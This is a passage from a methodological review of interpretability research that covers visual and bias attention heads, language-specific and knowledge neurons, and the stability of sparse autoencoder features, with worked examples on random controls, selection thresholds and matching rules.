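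For steering, the model sees four pictures in a grid and a multiple-choice question about one of them. Kadir and Sonntag steer the heads towards the correct picture, then towards a wrong one, and subtract the probabilities of the correct answer:

steering score = P(correct, steered to correct picture) − P(correct, steered to wrong picture)

If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.5, the score would be 0.2. Both measurements use the same image, question and heads, so any bias the model already had toward the correct answer cancels out.

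In the masking test, the model has to identify what a single picture shows. With the set of heads found using photographs, referring queries and the question's tokens, masking lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883. When the picture didn't show any of the possible answers, the probability rose from 0.217 to 0.230. The masking score is the drop in the first case minus the drop in the second. Because the second change was a rise of 0.013, the score is 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

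The second condition was meant to subtract general damage from masking, but the model was close to guessing there, so such damage would hardly show. Kadir and Sonntag therefore masked other large sets as well, including heads with strong attention sinks, three whole layers and 400 random heads. None of these scored above 0.025. The 100 heads that attended most to images overall scored −0.002, so a head's total attention to an image is a poor guide to whether the model needs that head.

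The next table shows results for four of the twelve definitions, all using photographs. For each set, it gives the number of 20 random control sets that scored at least as high.

| Query type and attention source | Masking score | Controls at least as high | Steering score | Controls at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last token | −0.002 | 17 of 20 | 0.159 | 7 of 20 |
| Ordinal, question | 0.036 | 0 of 20 | 0.169 | 4 of 20 |
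| Referring, last token | −0.002 | 15 of 20 | −0.132 | 16 of 20 |
| Referring, question | 0.126 | 0 of 20 | 0.148 | 8 of 20 |

Masking heads affected the model when the heads were chosen by their scores on the question's tokens, but not when they were chosen by their scores on the last token. Blocking the heads' attention to the image only at the question and answer options had as much effect as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last token had no effect. The model apparently takes in information from the image while processing the question, so a score measured at the last token misses the heads that do this.

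This held in most other models that Kadir and Sonntag tested but not in Qwen3.5-9B, where the last-token set scored 0.223 on masking, about the same as the sets found from the question's tokens. So the last token is the wrong place to look in only some models.

None of the twelve sets steered better than its random controls, but this result depends on how strongly the researchers steered. Before softmax, they added 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen region and subtracted 10,000 from those of the rest of the image. Numbers that large put all of a head's attention on the region, so the head also stops attending to the text. Random heads may change the answer simply because the intervention disrupts them so severely.

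A pilot with a value of 3 gave quite different results. This value still multiplies the region's attention relative to the rest of the image by e⁶, or about 400, but lets the head attend to text as well. The two sets found with referring queries and the question's tokens scored 0.869 and 0.789, above all five of their random controls. Five controls are too few to settle whether random heads steer just as well in general, but the pilot makes it premature to conclude that they do.

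### Why one random control set is not enough

The controls in these tests are matched by layer, so if a discovered set has seven heads in layer 20, each control has seven other heads from layer 20. Without this matching, a set might look special only because of the depth of its heads. Even with this matching, steering scores across the 240 random control sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and sets with the same number of heads in every layer could differ by as much as 1.1.

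Both earlier papers on visual heads compared the heads they found with a single random set. With a range this wide, heads that score 0.15 could look far better or far worse than random, depending on which set was drawn. The average of many controls can also mislead. The ordinal set found from the question's tokens had a steering score of 0.169, while its 20 controls averaged −0.056, but four of those controls did at least as well as the ordinal set.

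A simple calculation shows how many controls a claim needs. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the discovered set, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With one control, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2, however far the discovered set outscores the control. With 20 controls it is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve definitions, which lowers the threshold for the strongest result to about 0.0042. They therefore drew 250 controls for the two most promising sets, making a p-value of 1/251, or 0.0040, possible. Both sets had higher masking scores than all 250 controls, by more than 17 standard deviations.

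### Bias heads

The problem of random controls also affects claims about social bias. DiffHeads is a recent method for finding heads that make a model give biased answers and switching them off. It prompts the model to choose which of two social groups better fits a trait, and labels the answer unfair if the model picks one and fair if it declines. The bias heads are those that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (November 2026), Alam reproduced the method at a smaller scale on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

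The ranking of heads depended on how the model was asked to answer. In Qwen, scores from direct and step-by-step answers correlated at only 0.29 to 0.49. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine unfair step-by-step answers. Llama gave too few such answers to be included.

At first, the scores seemed to track answer length. In Qwen, a ranking of heads based only on whether answers were long or short had a correlation of −0.95 with the bias ranking. A refusal usually takes more words than a choice, so length and fairness went together in the data. Alam separated them by adding two prompts, one asking for a long explanation and one for a single short sentence. Among the short answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores.

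Across all four prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64% of that variation, while fairness alone explained 27%. Within each prompt, scores were still higher for unfair answers, but this is not enough to show that the heads encode bias, because 59 of the 60 short answers counted as unfair if they named one of the groups and fair if they didn't. The heads might respond to bias, or only to the model writing words such as "men" or "women".

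Switching off the selected heads did not reduce bias in any usable test. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose from 76.2% to 77.5%. The method's description is ambiguous about one part of the score. Scoring the heads under another reading gave a set that included only two of the original ten, and switching off that set raised the share to 87.3%. Switching off layer-matched random sets produced shares between 64.1% and 100%. A researcher who tested only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads were more harmful than random heads or less harmful, depending on the draw.

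Unfair answers fell by 12.7 points in one of the Llama tests, but Alam attributes this apparent improvement to damaged text. In that test, 31% of the answers were impossible to classify. Counting every answer not labelled unfair as fair would make such damage look even more like a success.

Alam also switched off the heads that contribute strongly to fair answers but not to unfair ones. This turned 8 refusals into unfair answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no unfair answers into refusals in either model. Alam takes this as proof that the procedure can detect a real effect. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where three of the nine usable random sets also produced only changes towards unfair answers, affecting 7, 12 and 19 questions. In Llama, the share of unfair answers was higher than with any of the random sets.

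## Neurons said to be specific to a language or a fact

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and about 352,000 neurons. Researchers have labelled some of these neurons as specific to one language, such as French or Chinese, usually by comparing how often a neuron is active on text in each language. The label therefore depends on what counts as active and which languages are compared.

### What counts as a neuron, and when it is active

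In most of this work, a neuron is one output of the activation function (the nonlinear step) in an MLP layer. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test that counts a neuron as active on a token if this output is above zero. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,359,872 neurons in Llama-2-7B, almost four times the number of activation function outputs. This total matches the combined number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the model's layers, including the attention modules, so Kojima and colleagues could select units that Tang and colleagues never considered.

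Zero is a natural cut-off for ReLU, whose output is never negative. Llama models use SiLU, whose output can fall to about −0.28, so a neuron below zero still contributes. These models also multiply each SiLU output by a second value, which can be negative, and the MLP passes on the product. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the SiLU output was positive about 25% of the time, with clear differences between languages. The product was positive about 50% of the time in every language. A test that counts positive values would therefore find little difference between languages if researchers applied it to the product, even though the product is what affects the rest of the model.

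### Language activation probability entropy

Tang and colleagues call their test language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, in up to seven languages, and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron was active. This is the neuron's activation rate p_k for language k. Dividing each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates gives shares that add up to one:

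q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

The score is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −(q_1 ln q_1 + q_2 ln q_2 + … + q_n ln q_n)

It is zero if the neuron is active in only one language, and reaches its maximum, ln n, if the neuron is equally active in all n languages. Here are four invented neurons:

| Activation rates | Shares | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 |
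| 0.004, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.73, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 | 0.44, 0.06, 0.06, 0.44 | 1.04 |

The second neuron is active on only one token in 250 even in its main language, but it has the same entropy as the first. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron's activation rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. Both neurons would fail this filter. They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assign each one to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold.

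Because the filter's threshold is a percentile, the activation rate it requires differs between models. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), the required rate was 53.1% of tokens for CodeLlama 7B and 55.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron active on 54% of tokens would pass only in CodeLlama.

LAPE selects a fixed 1% of a model's neurons by rank, so it selected exactly 4,587 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. Only their division among languages can vary. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues assigned 836 neurons to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other six languages. In total, some 23,000 neurons received about 34,500 language labels, an average of 1.5 each.

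A "language-specific" neuron can thus belong to several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points this out, then applies the same kind of score to SAE features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) requires a dominant language as well as low entropy, which would exclude a neuron equally active in two languages.

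### Dependence on the languages compared

The last two rows of the first table add a fourth language to the comparison for the first neuron. If the neuron is as active in the new language as in its main one, its entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.04, and it may lose its label or gain a second one. Its entropy rises to 0.89 even if it is mostly inactive in the new language. Scores from different sets of languages are therefore not comparable, and a neuron's label depends on how its rank changes relative to other neurons.

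In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and found that two closely related ones, Swedish and Danish, shared 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about three quarters of each language's total. In a study with Swedish but no other Scandinavian language, many of those neurons would probably have looked specific to Swedish.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* assigns each neuron to one language or to a group of languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, it assigned 27 neurons to Chinese alone and 232 to Chinese and Japanese together. Replacing the activations of the 27 raised the average loss per token on Chinese text by only 0.009. Replacing those of the 232 raised it by 1.24 on Chinese text and 0.92 on Japanese. If the comparison had not included Japanese, most of the 232 would presumably have counted as Chinese neurons.

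It is also unclear whether such neurons respond to a language or to its writing system. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese in LLaMA-2 70B, the model answered one question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. This is only one example, but the model had not simply lost Chinese, since it could still write it in Traditional characters.

### Rival definitions

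The simplest alternative is to select the neurons that are active on every sentence in a language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) used this rule as a baseline, counting a neuron as active when its activation was above zero. The rule doesn't compare languages, so one neuron can qualify for all of them. It also becomes stricter as the sample grows. A neuron with a 99% chance of being active on each sentence, independently, has a 37% chance of qualifying with 100 sentences and about a 0.004% chance with 1,000.

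Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, replaced the cut-off of zero with the 90th percentile of activations, then ranked neurons by how often they exceeded it. Their formula takes the percentile from the neuron's own activations in that language, but then every neuron would exceed its cut-off on about 10% of tokens and they could not be ranked. They presumably used a wider distribution, as their text suggests. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also ranks neurons by activation frequency within each language, to find neurons that languages share.

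Kojima and colleagues measure how well each neuron detects a given language. They average the neuron's output over the tokens of each text, rank 3,000 texts in six languages by this average, and calculate average precision, which is high if texts in the target language rank near the top. A neuron unrelated to language would score about 0.17, because one text in six is in the target language. They select the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest, since a neuron whose output is consistently low on French texts also distinguishes French from other languages.

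*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* builds a distribution of a neuron's full range of activations for each language. It measures the area shared by each pair of distributions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It then splits the languages into two groups whose distributions overlap as little as possible. If the largest overlap between the groups is below a cut-off (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B), it assigns the neuron to the smaller group.

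Four invented neurons show how these definitions differ. Suppose there are seven languages and each neuron's activation hardly varies within a language:

| Neuron | Activation in French | Activation in the other six | Always active in | LAPE label | Average precision for French | Distribution label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.1 | French | French | Highest | French |
| B | −0.1 | 1.0 | The other six | None | Lowest | French |
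| C | 3.0 | 1.0 | All seven | None | Highest | French |
| D | −0.05 | −0.25 | None | None | Highest | French |

All four neurons distinguish French perfectly, but LAPE finds only A. It misses B and C because they are active in six or seven languages and so have high entropy, and it filters out D because D is never active.

### How much the selected sets overlap

In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE identified 4,587 neurons, and the distribution method assigned 2,972 to single languages. The two sets share 989 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.15 (989 / 6,570). In SmolLM3-3B the overlap was 0.14. Two random sets of the same sizes in Llama would share about 30 neurons, so the methods clearly detect something in common, but two thirds of the distribution method's single-language neurons are not in LAPE's set. The comparison slightly understates the agreement because it leaves out the 654 neurons that the distribution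 method assigned to groups of languages, even though LAPE's set includes neurons shared between languages.

Small changes within the distribution method mattered far less. Changing the number of histogram bins from 50 to 800 left the selected set almost unchanged, with an overlap of at least 0.996. Three other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape gave overlaps of 0.92 to 0.99 with the original set. Two measures that also depend on the size of the activations gave overlaps of only 0.47 and 0.58.

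The paper tested the neurons by replacing each one's activation with its average over the other languages. Replacing the 989 neurons that both methods found had the most selective effect, raising loss by 0.265 in their own language and 0.001 in other languages. For the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE found, the increases were 0.103 and 0.021. For those that only the distribution method found, the increases were 0.295 and 0.004, so LAPE had missed many neurons that matter.

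However, the comparison between the full sets depends on the intervention. With this replacement, the distribution method's neurons did about twice as much damage in their own language as LAPE's, averaging 1.20 across the seven languages compared with 0.57. Setting activations to zero instead gave averages of 0.37 and 0.41. Because its set was smaller, the distribution method still did more damage per neuron, but it no longer did more in total.

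Much of the difference comes from neurons like B, especially in English. About 70% of the distribution method's English neurons had a negative average on English text. Setting all the method's English neurons to zero raised English loss by only 0.011, because their activations on English were already close to zero. Setting them to their averages from other languages raised it by 1.47. Moving a random set of neurons from the same layers equally far, relative to their usual variation, had almost no effect, so the size of the change does not explain the increase in loss.

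In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE found 61 English neurons, while the distribution method found 188, about as many as it found for Vietnamese. At least part of the shortage of English neurons under LAPE therefore seems to come from its cut-off at zero. This casts doubt on Tang and colleagues' suggestion that English has few specific neurons because a mainly English model needs fewer to support it.

Kojima and colleagues' results also support including neurons whose values are low in the target language. They fixed neurons at their median values for a target language and generated text freely with BLOOM-1b7. When they fixed the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for Chinese, 1% of the texts were in Chinese, compared with 89% when they fixed the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons. In XGLM-564M, though, fixing the highest-scoring neurons worked better for five of the six languages.

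### Where language neurons are

Early studies found language neurons concentrated at both ends of the network. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, roughly 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues used average precision to identify language neurons in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2 models, and found a similar pattern. But when Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, they found most of the neurons in layers 17 to 28 and few in the first half of the network.

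The layer counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* suggest that the choice of model explains more of this difference than the choice of definition:

| Model | Method | Share in first five layers | Share in last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 4% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distribution overlap, single languages | 5% | 73% |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | 12% | 48% |
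| SmolLM3-3B | Distribution overlap, single languages | 12% | 66% |

Language neurons are concentrated in the late layers of both models under both definitions. Neither model has a comparable concentration in its early layers, although some individual early layers in SmolLM3 have many language neurons. The paper describes these distributions as U-shaped, but an even spread would put 16% of Llama's language neurons and 14% of SmolLM3's in the first five layers.

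### Editing language neurons for cross-lingual transfer

Mondal and colleagues tested whether editing language neurons improves cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and performs it in another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples, then tested them in other languages on XNLI and XQuAD. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During the test, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as each neuron's mean or 90th percentile activation in that language.

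Neither LAPE nor the percentile definition produced a consistent improvement. On XNLI, the largest gain was 0.4 percentage points with LAPE and 0.6 with the percentile definition, even after picking the best of eight replacement values. Many edits lowered accuracy. The overall negative result therefore held under both definitions, but some individual results did not. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers in Chinese on XQuAD for Llama 3.1:

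| Replacement value | LAPE neurons | Percentile-based neurons |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 56 | 56 |
| Mean | 10 | 61 |
| 90th percentile | 3 | 56 |
| Zero | 33 | 55 |

With the mean as the replacement value, a study using only the percentile definition would have reported a gain of 5 points, while a study using only LAPE would have reported a loss of 46. With LAPE, a score that gives partial credit fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many of the wrong answers were partly right. Mondal and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two sets sharing few neurons, but they don't report the overlap.

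They also conclude that setting neurons to zero does little harm to task performance and may not really deactivate them. On XQuAD, zeroing Llama's percentile-based neurons did little harm, changing scores by at most one point, but zeroing its LAPE neurons lowered scores by 9 points in Vietnamese, 15 in Hindi and 23 in Chinese.

In a separate experiment, Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers and, within the MLPs, only the language neurons. Accuracy was about the same as when they trained ten random neurons per layer instead. This is weak evidence against language neurons, because training the attention layers may have been enough to learn the task.

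Later results are somewhat more positive, but mostly for a different kind of improvement. Gurgurov and colleagues added a value to each neuron's activation instead of replacing it, and reported modest gains or no change on most tasks. Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified LAPE neurons in six models. Amplifying the test language's own neurons changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by −0.8 to +1.3 points, while amplifying another language's neurons lowered average accuracy on the two reasoning benchmarks by 1.4 to 7.2 points.

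The edits are much better at changing which language a model writes in. Rahmanisa and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to translate English into "the target language" without naming it, while amplifying its Indonesian neurons. The BLEU score, which measures similarity to a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 1.1 to 25.0. When the prompt named Indonesian, the score rose only from 21.3 to 23.4. Kojima and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B. Editing the German neurons raised the score from 2.6 to 17.7 when the prompt named no language, but lowered it from 32.8 to 24.4 when the prompt asked for German. The neurons can evidently help select a language, but this doesn't mean they contain the skills needed to use it well.

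### Knowledge neurons

Dai et al. (2022) coined the term "knowledge neuron" for MLP neurons that they believed stored a fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They scored neurons by how much the probability of the correct answer depended on them, and kept those that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact. They adjusted the share of wordings in which a neuron had to score highly until facts had between two and five neurons on average, so the small number of neurons per fact was partly a result of this setting.

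*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) showed that the same editing methods could also change grammatical behaviour, and called the idea that MLP neurons store facts an oversimplification at best. If the procedure also finds neurons for choosing between "this" and "these", it may be detecting neurons that make a particular word more likely, whether or not a fact is involved.

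Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that different sets of neurons can store the same fact, so switching off one set might not change the model's answer. They also reported knowledge neurons that work across languages. A test like LAPE would tend to exclude these neurons because they are active in many languages.

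## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A model's architecture fixes its heads and neurons but not the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can change from one SAE training run to the next. "Feature" can mean either a property that the model represents, such as a word starting with S, or a single direction that an SAE has learned. An SAE feature is a good guide to a property only if it doesn't depend too much on how the researcher trained the SAE and is active whenever the property is present.

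### Dictionary size and sparsity

An SAE's decoder adds up the directions of the active features to approximate an activation vector h. Its encoder determines how active each feature is by computing

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

where σ sets most entries of z to zero. Researchers choose the dictionary size, which is the total number of features, and the sparsity, which is how many can be active at once. In a TopK SAE, they set sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest entries of z.

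The number of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the strength of its sparsity penalty both affect which features appear. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two features. An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no feature for blue. In a related effect called feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues described an example in 2023, when a feature for base64-encoded text split into three, including one for letters and one for digits.

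Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size gives the true list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of them, active on the phrase "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest counterpart.

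Leask and colleagues sorted features into new and duplicate ones using a similarity cut-off, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploring the data. A feature whose closest match has a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as new in GPT-2 but as a duplicate in Gemma. The number of new features depends on the cut-off, but the conclusion that small SAEs are incomplete depends on it much less, because adding features with low similarity generally improved the reconstruction.

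To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It approximated each direction as a combination of about four parts, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Many features are evidently combinations, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions and had its own dictionary size and sparsity, so there is no reason to think that its parts are atomic either.

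Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if a model builds its vectors from sparse atomic features, then under certain conditions SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

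This is compatible with the finding that small SAEs are incomplete, because the features that persisted make up 70% of the smallest of these six SAEs but only about 2% of the largest.

Peng and colleagues also found that feature splitting can reverse in larger SAEs. An SAE with 512 features had one for inputs starting with "a", which was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" feature covered most of the rest. At the largest sizes, a general "a" feature returned. However, the largest SAEs could use 128 features at once and the smaller ones only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 too, the drop in the "a" feature's coverage disappeared, so it was mainly due to sparsity rather than dictionary size.

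### Absorption and other silent features

Sparsity can also make a feature miss cases that it seems to cover. Let s be a direction for "starts with S" and w a direction for the word "short", so that the model's activation on "short" contains s + w. Two SAEs can reconstruct it perfectly:

| SAE | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Active on "short" | Active on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | w | Both | Feature 1 |
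| Absorbed | s | s + w | Feature 2 only | Feature 1 |

The second SAE uses fewer active features, so training favours it. Its first feature looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it does not activate on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss when one property implies another. In a small simulation with four known properties, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general property.

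Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in Gemma-2-2B. The SAE had a feature that identified words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" that feature was inactive and a feature for the word itself was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant after they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

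Counting such cases requires further cut-offs. Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the main features did not activate on it and the feature with the largest ablation effect passed two thresholds. That feature's similarity to the first-letter direction had to exceed 0.025, and its effect had to be at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. They chose both thresholds by inspecting the data, and they consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out absorption by several features at once. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and larger and sparser ones showed more.

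Researchers usually name a feature by reading texts on which it is active, so they don't see the texts on which it is inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's examples and measured how often the feature was active on them. In an SAE with a million features, they looked at 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor text quality doesn't explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

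Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied size and sparsity separately in TopK SAEs and reached a different conclusion. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the chance that a rare feature stayed active on a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.570. But the studies cover different ranges. Tian and colleagues' dictionaries were up to 80 times larger, and they included features with as few as 15 examples in two million tokens, while Huang and colleagues' "rare" features were active at least 0.5% of the time.

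### Rules for matching features between runs

Researchers can also train an SAE twice with the same settings and data, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights. The features come out in a different order each time, so researchers can't match them by number. They usually compute the cosine similarity between decoder directions instead, and count two features as the same if the similarity is at least some cut-off, most often 0.7.

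Suppose a researcher trains four SAEs, picks one feature from the first, and finds the most similar feature in each of the other three. The similarities are 0.72, 0.68 and 0.74.

| Cut-off | Runs with a match | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 3 | Stable |
| 0.70 | 2 of 3 | Mixed |
| 0.75 | 0 of 3 | Absent |

A shift of 0.05 in either direction changes the label. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, exclude mixed features when training a classifier to tell stable features from unstable ones, so at 0.70 this feature would be left out.

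The number of runs compared also affects which features count as stable. Lim and colleagues mainly compare each SAE with two others and require a match in both. A feature that recurs in 80% of all possible runs would pass 64% of the time (0.8²). With three comparisons, it would pass 51% of the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs and called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the others, or at least 91 of 95. A feature that recurs in 80% of runs would almost never pass this test.

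A matching rule also has to specify whether two features can share a counterpart. If two features in one SAE both have a similarity above 0.7 to the same feature in another, many-to-one matching counts both as found. One-to-one matching gives each feature a different partner to maximize total similarity, so one of the two would have to be matched with a different feature. The choice made little difference for Gerasimov and colleagues, whose sets of matched features under the two rules had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

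Requiring the encoders to agree can matter much more. The decoder direction determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder direction determines when it is active, so two features can agree on one but not the other. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied both a loose and a strict matching rule to them. The loose rule requires only a decoder similarity above 0.7, while the strict rule also requires an encoder similarity above 0.7 and requires one-to-one matching to select the same partner by encoder and by decoder.

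| Training | Features matched, loose rule | Features matched, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 42.9% | 12.5% |

Under the loose rule, the penalty made features slightly less reproducible. Under the strict rule, it made them about seven times more reproducible.

Measuring strictly shared features as a percentage of live features can exaggerate such gains. In SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-70M, the penalty raised this percentage from under 2% to about 35%. But it also disabled most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features live in the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely. At those rates, the number of shared features would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600, so much of the percentage increase came from losing features that were not shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training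 a smaller SAE would give much of the same benefit, though they didn't test this.

### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the strict rule to language models. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear explanations, so an interpretable feature may still not appear when another SAE is trained.

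The 30% is far above chance. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and no feature reached 0.7 when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one SAE's directions. The matches also seem to be real counterparts. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k set to 64 or 128, a stable feature and its best match were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

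Gerasimov and colleagues report much more agreement between runs. In GPT-2, a feature had a match in about 75% of other runs on average. They required only the decoders to agree, which makes matches easier to find, but they also used smaller dictionaries and a different model. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries share more features across runs, so the looser matching rule alone can't explain the difference in results.

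The type of SAE makes a large difference too. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, with the same dictionary size throughout:

| SAE type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
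| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Raising the similarity cut-off lowered the share of features counted as stable for every type but didn't change the ranking of types, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. Longer training didn't remove the instability. About 8% of features in the main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

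In TopK SAEs, features become less stable as k rises. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. No setting is obviously right, because a high k improves reconstruction but makes features less reproducible and less reliable on paraphrases, while a low k makes splitting and absorption more likely.

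Unstable features also seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared masking stable features with masking four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Masking the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. A feature with a good explanation may still be unstable. In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, SAE features could still get high explanation scores, but few of them were stable.

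### Subspaces as units

A feature can fail to recur because the new SAE has missed that part of the model's activations, or because it has divided the same part differently. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular features, x, y and z. Another has these three instead:

- (2x + 2y − z) / 3
- (−x + 2y + 2z) / 3
- (2x − y + 2z) / 3

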